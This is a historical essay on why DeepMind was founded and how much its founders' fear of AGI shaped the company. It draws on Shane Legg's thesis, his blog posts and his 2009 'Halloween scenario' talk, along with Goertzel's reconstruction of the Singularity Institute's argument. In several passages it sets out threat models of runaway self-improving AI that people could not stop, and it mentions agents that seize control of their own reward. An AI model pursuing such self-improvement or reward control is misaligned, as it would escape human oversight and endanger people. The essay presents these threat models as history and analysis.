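# Why DeepMind was founded: the "solve intelligence" mission and the role of AGI risk

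## The three founders and the question in dispute

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Google bought the company in January 2014 and in 2023 merged it with another of its laboratories, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. DeepMind's best-known earlier programs are AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

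Nobody disputes that the founders set out to build AGI, but accounts differ on how much its danger motivated them. Some people close to the company say the project began from fear of what AGI might do. Others describe a scientific venture in which one founder happened to be worried, or a company that found its concern for safety useful some years later.

The founders incorporated DeepMind Technologies Limited on 23 September 2010, but Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* gives 15 November 2010 as the official founding date. The plan was older than either date, since Hassabis had already shown the company's name to a conference audience that August. Hodson's article, published in the magazine *1843* in 2019, draws on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. Hassabis declined to be one of them.

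### The founders

Hassabis grew up in north London, learned chess at four and by thirteen was the second-best player in the world for his age. He finished school two years early and went to work for the games studio Bullfrog Productions, where he helped create *Theme Park*, an amusement park simulation game that sold millions of copies. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he started his own studio, Elixir, in 1998. Its most ambitious game was meant to simulate the politics of an entire country, but Elixir eventually released a much reduced version. Hassabis closed the studio in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where his research showed that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences.

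Charles Matthews, a Go player who mentored Hassabis at Cambridge, told Hodson that this sequence was deliberate. Matthews said that at 20, Hassabis had already decided that he needed certain things in place before he could work on AI at the level he wanted. He learned to manage people at Elixir and learned about the brain through his doctorate. Matthews was speaking some two decades later, and hindsight makes any career look more planned than it was. Still, the order of the jobs fits his account. The motive he describes is ambition, and he doesn't mention danger. Hassabis led DeepMind until August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he then became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations.

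Legg, a New Zealander, came to AGI through theoretical work. He wrote his master's thesis on Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical method of prediction that uses every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. He later worked at Webmind, a start-up founded by the AI developer Ben Goertzel, and in the early 2000s the two popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". For his doctorate, in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, he worked on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, which cannot be built because it needs unlimited computing power. He finished the thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and met Hassabis at UCL the following year. He had written about the dangers of AGI before DeepMind was founded. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) gives his present title as Chief AGI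 Scientist.

Suleyman's background was in social work and politics. As a teenager he helped set up the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service, and at 19 he dropped out of Oxford, where he was studying philosophy and theology. He worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London, Ken Livingstone, and then started a consultancy that applied conflict-resolution methods to social problems. He knew Hassabis through his best friend, Hassabis's younger brother. He left DeepMind for a policy job at Google in 2019, co-founded another AI company, Inflection, in 2022, and has run Microsoft's consumer AI division, Microsoft AI, since 2024.

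All three now talk publicly about the risks of advanced AI. Legg and Hassabis signed the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that opened in September 2026. According to Constantin, the essay lists loss of control over self-improving systems among its concerns. That same month, *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reported Suleyman's call for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026) reported that in November he described AI that improves AI as a dangerous capability. These statements are not evidence of the founders' views in 2010. If anything, they are a reason to treat the founders' later memories with care, because people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were.

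### AGI, and the fear of it, around 2010

AGI risk is the possibility that an AGI, or a more capable successor, causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The successor that worries people most is a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person across most intellectual tasks. "Safety" here means work or rules that aim to reduce AGI risk. Companies also use "safety" and "ethics" to refer to privacy, fairness and other social harms. In 2016, for example, DeepMind set up a health division, whose work required access to British patients' records, and Suleyman appointed a panel of outside reviewers to monitor it. The panel was a safeguard for patients, so it is not evidence about whether anyone feared AGI.

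In 2009 very few AI researchers would have said they were working towards AGI. Existing programs each did one narrow task. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), DeepMind was founded before machines could reliably tell a cat from a dog. In the early 2000s, talking about AGI put a researcher on the "lunatic fringe", and by the end of the decade the subject was only slightly more respectable. Worry about AGI was even rarer, since most researchers did not expect to see it and saw little point in fearing it.

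So few people took AGI seriously at the time that enthusiasts and worriers read the same blogs and went to the same conferences. A DeepMind founder's association with people who feared AGI is therefore weaker evidence that the founder shared their fears than it would be now, when someone who wants to build AGI has plenty of other places to go.

Much of this small community centered on the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a US nonprofit concerned with AGI risk that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute's central idea was Friendly AI, an AI designed from the start to be reliably good for humanity rather than built first and corrected later.

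A good picture of the institute's position, from a critic who knew it well, dates from the very weeks in which DeepMind was starting up. On 29 October 2010 Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, set out what he took to be the reasoning of the people around the institute. He had been its director of research and was still an adviser. He complained that he had never found the argument written down clearly, so he assembled it himself from conversations and scattered texts:

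1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably be indifferent to people.
2. Human values are complicated and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having no respect for them at all.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI was provably Friendly to begin with, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

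Together, these steps imply that anyone who builds advanced AGI without such a proof will probably end the human race. Goertzel found the first step plausible and doubted the others. He argued that human values have changed a great deal over history and have proved fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a system had obvious general intelligence at the level of a very clever person, and he expected gradual progress to that point. He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof, because theories of physics get revised, nobody knows how to turn "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal, and he suspected that any capable system running on realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable.

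He nevertheless agreed that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. Others held the much stronger belief that it very probably would unless someone first solved Friendly AI, and the difference matters for DeepMind. Goertzel reasoned that a person who fully accepts the stronger belief should not build AGI, or even publish theories about how to build it, and should work on a provably safe design instead. That, he wrote, was why the institute's own researchers were doing no practical AGI work.

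The founders of DeepMind set out to build AGI, so they probably did not accept both the stronger belief and everything Goertzel thought followed from it. They could still have feared AGI. A founder could hold the weaker belief and plan to be careful, or even think catastrophe likely and still go ahead, reasoning that somebody was going to build AGI anyway and it had better be somebody who was worried. Goertzel himself thought that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, and he recommended building early, limited systems, studying how they behaved, and then deciding whether to continue or pause.

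### Five accounts of the founding

Participants, journalists and critics have explained DeepMind's origins in at least five ways. At their strongest, the accounts are these:

- Safety was there before the company. The founders already believed that AGI could be catastrophic, and they started DeepMind so that people who took the danger seriously would be the ones to build it.
- The aim was scientific, and safety was mainly Legg's concern. Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines since his youth and would have started an AGI company whether or not anyone was afraid of the result.
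- The founders held different aims together. Hassabis wanted scientific discovery, Legg wanted AGI to arrive safely and Suleyman wanted to relieve social problems, and a single company could serve all of these without anyone having to settle which came first.
- Safety gained weight later. It was a minor theme in 2010 and grew when it helped the founders to keep control of their technology, recruit researchers or protect their reputation.
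- The company grew out of a futurist movement in which fear of AGI and desire for it went together. The same people expected AGI to save the world or to end it, and to ask which feeling drove them is to separate what they did not.

Goertzel's post shows that the last of these describes at least some real people. He did not want the human race wiped out, he hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing", and he argued that if AGI were held back for speculative reasons, people it could have cured would die. He had no part in DeepMind, though, and Hassabis and Suleyman need not have shared a mood that was common in the movement.

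Some of these accounts can be true together. The founders could have been sincerely concerned about safety in 2010 and still have benefited from that concern in a negotiation in 2014, so proof that they benefited would not show that they had invented it. The accounts conflict most sharply over whether Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman would have started the same company if none of them had ever thought AGI dangerous. No document can settle that outright, but what the founders wrote and did can make one answer more believable than the other.

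### What "central" could mean

Part of the quarrel is verbal. People who call safety "central" to DeepMind's founding can have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that it was a reason to start, and that without the fear the company would not have existed or would have been noticeably different. They may mean that it was a condition on how to proceed, so that the founders wanted AGI for other reasons but would pursue it only in certain ways, such as keeping some results secret or slowing down as they got close. They may mean how the company used its money and staff, including how many people it paid to work on safety and what those people produced. Or they may mean a binding commitment that somebody else could enforce if the founders changed their minds.

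A company's founding motive, its later conduct and its effects can differ. Someone could start a company out of fear of AGI and still spend almost nothing on safety for years, reasoning that there was no AGI yet to make safe. A company that began in pure curiosity could later sign a strict safety contract. Founders with the best motives could also make matters worse. The interviewer in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more to speed up AI's capabilities or its safety. An answer would describe the company's effects but leave open why anyone founded it.

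The evidence is mixed in kind as well as in content. It includes blog posts, talks, a contract that outsiders know only through journalists, and interviews given many years afterwards. Four questions help in weighing any one piece of it:

1. Was the source made at the time? A contemporaneous source is a document or recording from the time of the event itself. A recollection comes later, and details shift. Hodson writes, for example, that Hassabis, "when still in school", told Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to solve its social problems. Hassabis finished school in 1992, when Suleyman was seven or eight. Perhaps the phrase refers to Suleyman's schooldays, or perhaps the conversation moved in the retelling.
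2. Who was speaking to whom? A founder had reason to stress the danger to an investor who feared AGI, and to keep quiet about it among academics who thought the whole subject silly.
3. Which sense of "central" does it support? A private worry might explain why someone joined, yet it tells us nothing about budgets.
4. Did acting on it cost anything? Talk is cheap. Turning down money, giving up control or assigning scarce researchers to safety is not.

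These questions can be applied to DeepMind's 2019 reply to Hodson, who had asked about a confidential agreement with Google on who would control AGI. The company would not discuss the agreement, but said that ethics oversight and governance had been a priority "from the earliest days". It was recalling this nine years later, while answering a journalist on an awkward subject, and "ethics" may or may not include AGI risk. At most, the statement supports the idea of a condition on how to proceed, and the company gave up nothing by making it. If Hodson's sources described the agreement correctly, it is much better evidence, because a seller who insists on keeping control of the most valuable thing it might ever make risks the buyer refusing or paying less.

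## What Shane Legg wrote about AGI risk before DeepMind

The best evidence of what any DeepMind founder thought about AGI risk before 2010 comes from Legg, who wrote about it in public. Between 2007 and the end of 2009 he wrote a research paper, a doctoral thesis, blog posts and comments on other people's blogs, and he gave a talk that the blogger David Wood wrote up two days later. He could not have tailored any of this to DeepMind's later reputation. He agreed with the Singularity Institute that the danger was real, but thought the institute's plan for dealing with it would almost certainly fail.

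### How Legg measured intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) complained that nobody really knows what intelligence is, which they considered an especially awkward problem for machines with senses, bodies and abilities quite unlike ours. They took experts' definitions of human intelligence, picked out their common features and turned them into an equation. Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), expressed the idea behind the equation in words, defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

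The equation grew out of Hutter's AIXI model, in which an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment replies with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but it starts out not knowing what kind of environment it is in. AIXI chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives each one a starting weight. Environments that take a longer program to describe get less weight, and every extra bit of program halves it.
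2. It checks those environments against everything that has happened so far and shifts weight towards the ones that fit.
3. For each action it could take, it works through all the possible futures, assuming that it will go on choosing as well as it can.
4. It takes the action with the highest average future reward, counting each environment according to its weight.

AIXI needs these weights in order to choose. Legg and Hutter used the same weights to give marks to other agents:

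Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ V

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum (Σ) runs over every computable environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Suppose there were only three environments. One rewards the agent for repeating a single action, another for alternating between two actions, and the third is chess. The numbers below are invented, and a real program for chess would be far longer than six bits.

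| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2⁻ᴷ | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one action | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternate two actions | 3 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 6 | 0.0156 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Score Υ** | | | **0.327** | **0.016** |

The learner scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.0156, or about 0.327. The chess program plays perfectly but scores about a twentieth of that, because it can do nothing else and chess carries little weight. Legg accepted results like this one. He worked out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a trivial program that could only learn to predict endless 0s or endless 1s, and admitted that most people would expect the reverse.

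The equation doesn't consider whether a goal is good. If chess were replaced with an equally complex environment that rewards the agent for emptying people's bank accounts, every figure in the table could stay the same. An agent that got better at the theft would count as more intelligent. Legg wanted to measure ability. When critics asked about consciousness, emotion or the soul, he wrote that "our goal is to build powerful and flexible machines" and that such things mattered to him only if they changed an agent's measurable performance.

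At one point Legg came close to what researchers now treat as a safety problem. An agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum for ever, which he compared to a person taking the "perfect" drug. He treated this as a flaw in the definition and fixed it by putting the source of reward in the environment, outside the agent. He did not discuss what a real machine might do to gain control of that source.

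In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong later used AIXI as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent that could have more or less any goal. He was defending a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent. Legg's mathematics is consistent with that view, but he did not use it to argue that AGI was dangerous. His warning, in the last chapter of his doctoral thesis, has a different basis.

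### The warning at the end of the thesis

Much of the thesis came from papers Legg had written with Hutter. Legg noted that the closing chapter was his own and previously unpublished, so it is a better guide to his own views than the rest.

Most of its 14 pages argue that superintelligent machines are possible and that nobody can rule out their being built in the foreseeable future. A human brain runs on about 25 watts and has to be small enough to carry around, while a computer can fill a building. Signals in a microchip travel about 4 million times faster than signals in a nerve fibre. He discussed making a practical version of AIXI, simulating the brain's cortex, and evolving intelligence inside a computer. He would not say how likely any of these was to work, but he said it was not obvious that they would all fail.

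In the last two and a half pages he asked whether building such machines was a good idea, and reasoned roughly like this:

- Once somebody had convincingly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, people would soon build a much larger and more powerful one.
- Since designing machines is itself intellectual work, a very intelligent machine could design better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good had predicted in 1965 that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion".
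- Human beings dominate life on earth because of their intelligence, so the consequences of something far surpassing it are hard to imagine. They could include unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario".
- Even a small chance of this in the foreseeable future is reason to prepare early. Moral and social thinking moves slowly, and people who waited until AGI seemed close would have no time to think it through.

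Legg gave racial and gender equality as examples of principles that now look obvious but took centuries of debate. The argument requires only a small probability of disaster and very high stakes, so it holds even if AGI is unlikely to arrive and unlikely to cause a disaster if it does.

Legg gave the nightmare scenario one sentence in the chapter and did not explain how it would come about or why a machine might harm people. Goertzel later reconstructed the institute's reasoning in four steps, of which only rapid self-improvement appears in the chapter. Legg did not claim that an AGI without a proof of safety would probably be fatal. He wrote that "power amplifies intention", which could be a worry about a machine's owners as much as about the machine.

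Some later readers have read more into the thesis than Legg wrote. Its closing chapter does not argue that alignment (getting an AI's goals to match what people want) is the hardest problem humanity will ever face, though a web summary also called *Machine Super Intelligence* says he used his framework to reason about why it is. Legg did write in the thesis that if there is ever to be anything like absolute power, a superintelligent machine would come close to it. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him without that condition, as saying in interviews that superintelligent AI will be "something approaching absolute power". It also quotes him calling AI "the number one risk for this century", a much stronger remark that echoes an interview he gave in 2011, after DeepMind had started.

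Legg was friendly towards the Singularity Institute, though not uncritical. He thought it was perhaps the leading organisation working on safe and beneficial AI, and he listed the well-known speakers at its 2007 conference, including the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. He also noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's principal researcher, had not yet published in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. He mentioned that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was studying whether AIXI could help people research the safety of intelligent machines. That idea has lasted, and *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* lists a talk Hutter gave in November 2024 on "ASI Safety via AIXI", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

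A thesis committee had no obvious reason to reward this warning, and Legg described superintelligent machines as an almost taboo subject among researchers. The abstract in the university's notice of his defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), mentions only a "more speculative note" at the end, on whether such machines might exist and what they would mean, with nothing about a nightmare. The warning probably did him little harm, but he didn't need it to get his degree.

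It may have helped him outside the university. The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence*, a notice for his 2009 talk, mentions that he won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize on completing his doctorate. The prize came after the thesis, and the Swiss National Science Foundation had funded the research, so it would be unfair to conclude that the institute had bought his praise, though he may have known about the prize when he wrote the chapter. The prize does show that he had a real connection with the institute by 2008.

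Legg was gloomier in blog comments he addressed to Yudkowsky around this time. He wrote that he could understand Yudkowsky not wanting to spend ten years trying to define what "right" means "and likely failing". He also wrote that very little could stop a superintelligent machine "on a mission", except perhaps another superintelligence. If he was right on both points, people would probably fail to give such a machine good goals and then be unable to stop it.

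Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg* is undated, but Legg referred to his thesis and seems to have meant the 2010s by "the next decade", which suggests 2008 or 2009. Legg said he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety but was "not expecting much", because the problem was so tricky. He expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. When Despres asked what he would love to accomplish before he died, Legg said he wanted to invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world a much better place.

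Legg was not paid for these answers, which he gave alongside his views on cryonics and Steven Spielberg. They are good evidence that he cared about safety before DeepMind. They are also evidence that he wanted to build AGI for its own promise, and not only because he feared it.

### "Funding safe AGI"

In August 2009 Legg explained in a blog post, *Funding safe AGI*, why he disagreed with the institute. "From the outside", it seemed to him that the institute considered AGI so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project could build it safely, and only if the project could prove its system correct. He thought this plan would almost certainly fail, because it meant "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that".

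Legg suggested that the institute become a parent organisation, "a kind of AGI VC company". It would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones with new ideas, while developing general ideas about AGI safety in the background. When one of the teams began to make serious progress, the institute would shift its effort to making that team's design as safe as possible.

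In the post, Legg took for granted that safety matters, and its title is about funding *safe* AGI. He disagreed with the institute about method. A proof of safety is not much use if another group builds AGI first, and a project that has to prove everything before it builds anything will probably be slow. If somebody else is going to build AGI anyway, it seems better to have influence over the groups likely to build it first. He also allowed that nobody yet knew which kind of design would work, which was reasonable in 2009.

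But the comparison with venture capital is weaker than it looks. An investor who backs ten start-ups can lose only the money, and one big success pays for the nine failures. With AGI, the successful team is the one that could do the damage, so backing more teams also raises the risk of disaster. Whether that risk is worth taking depends mostly on how much safety work can help when it comes late.

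Whether Legg's plan is safer than the institute's depends on how much late safety work helps, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the provably safe project has a 5% chance of finishing first and is certain to be safe if it does. The teams Legg would back have a combined 50% chance of finishing first, and an AGI built by anyone else has a 20% chance of being safe. The institute's plan then leads to a safe outcome 24% of the time (5%, plus a fifth of the remaining 95%). If late safety work gives the backed teams a 60% chance of building a safe AGI, Legg's plan leads to a safe outcome 40% of the time. If late work does little and their chance is only 25%, his plan leads to a safe outcome 22.5% of the time, slightly worse than the institute's. This calculation leaves out the possibility that funding several teams would bring AGI sooner and leave less time to prepare.

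For late safety work to help, Legg's plan needs a period when a team is clearly making progress but its system is not yet dangerous. His thesis gives some reason to doubt that this period would be long. In it, he had written that a much more powerful machine would soon follow the first convincing one, and that people who waited until AGI looked close would have waited too long. The background safety work partly answers this objection, because the parent organisation would not be starting from nothing. How fully it does so depends on whether general safety ideas, developed before anyone knows what the AGI looks like, fit the design that succeeds.

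The thesis also illustrates the problem with an example from Hutter, in which an agent must choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward and the other to none, and the agent can never come back. Even AIXI can only guess, because it learns from experience and would find out what was behind a door only after going through it. People who agreed with the institute thought that building the first AGI might be a choice of this kind. Legg's plan makes more sense if the early systems are weak enough for people to survive their mistakes, which was also Goertzel's view.

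Another difficulty is that Legg's outline needs the parent organisation to redirect a team's work when the team is on the verge of AGI and has least reason to listen. A parent has most power over struggling teams that need its money. A team that close to AGI would easily find other backers, and it would have rivals close behind. A contract might deal with this, but only if everyone had signed it early on.

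DeepMind followed this proposal only in part. Legg had imagined an organisation that oversaw several competing teams and could drop any of them, whereas DeepMind was a single company, more like one of the teams such an organisation might have funded. Like Legg, it was unwilling to wait for a proof of safety. The post therefore helps explain how someone who took the danger seriously could help found an AGI company. It doesn't show that he had a company in mind when he wrote it, and he addressed the suggestion to an existing nonprofit.

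### The Halloween scenario

On 31 October 2009, Legg gave a talk at Birkbeck College in London, organised by the UK Transhumanist Association. He was by then a postdoctoral researcher at UCL's Gatsby Unit, a centre for computational neuroscience, and one of his lectures first drew Hassabis to him. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, put the Birkbeck audience at 50 people and described in detail the last of Legg's 43 slides, titled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario".

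Legg began the slide with assumptions about what would be true by the early 2020s:

- Desktop computers capable of a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would be widely available.
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, a type of neural network with many layers.
- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain does reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward.

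From these he concluded that many research groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results and then gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would be about a thousand times faster than the desktop machines. The problem, listed at the bottom of the slide, was that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

Legg had spent most of the talk defending the assumptions, including about 30 slides and 100 minutes on machine intelligence. That part included MC-AIXI, a cut-down version of AIXI that could run on a computer. The program had learned noughts and crosses and a simple form of *Pac-Man* without being given any strategy, and was starting to learn draughts. To support his claim about the brain, Legg had asked researchers in the field whether they would understand its reinforcement learning system before 2020. They typically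 said they would, well before then.

The scenario is more specific than anything in the thesis, with a date and a sequence of events, and it suggests even less warning time than *Funding safe AGI* did. A group could have a promising but harmless program on a desktop computer, move it to a machine a thousand times as powerful, and find that it behaved very differently. Wood thought that superintelligence might suddenly appear at this point, with completely unpredictable results, though that may have been his own interpretation of the slide.

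Wood considered two responses. People could try to move researchers from other AGI work into Friendly AI, but this looked very hard with research going on independently in so many countries. Or they could hope that AGI would take longer than Legg expected, which Wood thought reckless. One of his readers, Dirk Bruere, suspected that nobody could create Friendly AI until they understood AGI, by which time it might be too late. In his August post, Legg suggested another response, getting close enough to the leading teams to influence them. Someone who believed the slide could reasonably conclude that staying out of AGI research would make hardly any difference to when AGI arrived, but Wood did not report Legg drawing that conclusion.

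The slide's importance is easy to overstate. Wood admitted that it might be unfair to concentrate on the climax of such a wide-ranging talk. The published outline listed whether to build a superintelligent machine as the last of seven topics, after questions such as what intelligence is and how AIXI works. The audience was also sympathetic, since a transhumanist meeting was among the few places in London where nobody would ridicule the subject. Still, Legg chose to end on the missing safety theory rather than the exciting technology, though the audience would probably have been happy with either.

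### The forecast of December 2009

Two months later Legg published his yearly review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). For ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025, but he now replaced the single date with a probability distribution. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the average was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

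He based this partly on computing power. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020, and concluded that hardware was unlikely to be the obstacle any more and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He thought neuroscientists were close to understanding how the brain learns from reward, but that the cortex was much harder and they would be of little help with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something good enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI.

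These dates were early even among enthusiasts. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises the answers of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 AI would pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. That date is four years after the end of Legg's range. The two milestones are not quite the same, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that he was unusually confident.

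Carl Shulman asked Legg in the comments how he could be 90% sure of such a narrow window when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI gave roughly similar estimates, but conceded that they were quite likely a biased sample. In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, the blogger Al Fin objected that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so faster computers and cleverer programs would not necessarily lead to it. Al Fin disputed Legg's dates but did not discuss whether AGI would be safe.

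Legg did not mention safety in the post either. With the October slide in mind, though, the dates are worrying. He expected no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s, and he thought the most likely year for human-level AGI was 2025. He also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. That would be a serious problem for his August proposal that people should concentrate on safety once a team had made serious progress, because they would first have to agree that it had.

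Legg hinted at worry only once, in the comments. Shulman told him that Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher with expertise in both AI and neuroscience, strongly disagreed with his estimates, and Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." He didn't say why, but someone who wanted to invent AGI would probably hope for that only if he thought the world needed more time.

In another reply, Legg said that most of the AGI researchers he knew never used the term in their papers because they feared colleagues would think them cranks. If they hid even their ambition to build AGI, the lack of any expressed fear of it in their papers is very weak evidence of what they believed.

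## How the founders met and the plan to "solve intelligence"

Hassabis and Legg met at UCL in 2009, the year Hassabis finished his doctorate. Legg was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Unit. Accounts of the meeting agree on these details but differ on what drew the two men together. According to one, it was a lecture about the danger of AGI.

### The lecture of 2009

Hassabis first bonded with Legg at a 2009 lecture on the danger that superintelligent machines might subjugate or destroy human beings, according to Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist whose biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, appeared in March 2026. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, says they met at "an AI safety lecture".

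Legg gave at least two talks in 2009 that could be the lecture Mallaby describes. In his December forecast, he mentioned recently speaking at the Gatsby Unit on "the singularity", the futurists' term for runaway growth in machine intelligence. The place fits, since Hassabis and Legg both had ties to the unit. The subject is less certain, because the only detail Legg gave of the talk's content was a graph of the speed of the world's fastest computers. His Halloween talk at Birkbeck, a few minutes' walk from UCL, fits Mallaby's description of the subject better, since it ended on the lack of a theory of Friendly AI. But Wood does not mention Hassabis being there. Legg may also have used much the same material for both talks. The Gatsby talk is more likely to be the one, but nothing firmly connects it to Mallaby's lecture.

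Other accounts don't mention the lecture. TIME's 2023 profile of Legg says only that he met Hassabis while both were researchers at UCL. A promotional biography of Legg says they met at the Gatsby Unit and that a shared curiosity about AI's potential to benefit society became DeepMind's founding idea. It doesn't mention danger, but promotional material is unlikely to bring up human extinction, so the omission means little. Mallaby's version has a different weakness, because he did his interviews more than a decade later, when the heads of AI companies routinely talked about the danger.

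Even if Mallaby is right about the lecture, fear may not have been what the two men had in common. Anyone who warned about superintelligence in 2009 was also saying it was possible, which few people believed then. Legg discussed the danger only at the end of his Birkbeck talk, and a listener who had wanted to build AGI since his teens could have been delighted by everything before that.

The order of events gives some support to this reading. Hodson reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit of August 2010 to meet Peter Thiel, who funded it, and ask him to invest. If so, Hassabis was already looking for money in about August 2009, before the Birkbeck talk and probably before the one at the Gatsby Unit. The lecture would then have given him a partner for a project he already had in mind. But the inference is weak, because "a year" is a round figure from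 an article published in 2019, and Mallaby's lecture could have been an earlier talk.

At the end of 2009, Legg hoped to spend most of 2010 studying machine-learning methods that might do the job of the brain's cortex. There was also talk of his writing a long paper with Gatsby neuroscientists on what AGI designers could learn from the brain. He didn't mention a company, perhaps because there wasn't one yet or because he didn't want to announce it on his blog.

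### What each founder wanted

In a June 2026 conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published with a transcript, Hassabis said he had been working for more than 30 years towards "the ultimate tool for science". Physics was his favourite subject at school, and he wanted to understand the nature of time and reality. He decided there were too many big questions to tackle in one lifetime, and that a machine that helped the best scientists work much faster would let him make progress on all of them. He also hoped that building an intelligent machine would help explain human minds, including consciousness, creativity and dreaming.

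He added that if the company hadn't worked out, he would have found some other way to do this, "in academia or wherever". This suggests he would have pursued AGI even if nobody had thought it dangerous. He did not mention danger when he described the original plan, but he wasn't avoiding the subject, since in the same conversation he worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and called for regulation.

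There are signs that Hassabis's ambition predated his Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, although by 2026 the prize could have led him to remember science as the goal all along. Hodson writes that in 1997, twelve years before meeting Legg, Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player.

Mallaby's biography also describes a less purely scientific side of Hassabis. According to tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of the book, Hassabis read the novel *Ender's Game* during his doctorate and felt that somebody had written a book about him. Its hero is a boy genius who trains on a space station and becomes responsible for the survival of the human race. *Book review*, an essay on the biography from the forum LessWrong, sees a tension between identifying with Ender and wanting to be a pure scientist. A person who identified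 with Ender might well care about AGI risk, but he might also simply want to be in charge when the important thing happened.

Legg told TIME that more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he first estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the prediction seriously enough to go back to university, and began his doctorate in 2003. By the time he met Hassabis, he had also written that AGI might lead to a nightmare and that he would like to help make it safe. He is the only one of the three whose concern about AGI risk is documented from before the company existed.

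Legg's colleagues seem to have noticed his forecasts about AGI at least as much as his fear of it. In Versolexis' *Why AGI Is Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution*, a transcript of a 2026 interview, Hassabis recalled that Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would arrive, at a time when almost everyone thought AI was a dead end. Legg also used to talk to job applicants about the timing and the risks. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, came away from these conversations worried about her children's future. Legg told TIME that many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and that he did it partly to see how comfortable they were thinking beyond the current state of the art.

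Suleyman came to AI through politics. He told the story to Reid Hoffman in *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview marking his move to Hoffman's venture capital firm, Greylock. In 2009 he worked at the climate negotiations in Copenhagen, trying to get academics, researchers and charities to take a common position on deforestation. The talks were disappointing, and he concluded that such large agreements were too hard to reach. Meanwhile, Facebook had gained an enormous number of users in a few years and was changing how they behaved. Suleyman decided that technology would be the most important thing to happen in his lifetime, and he looked for people to start a company with.

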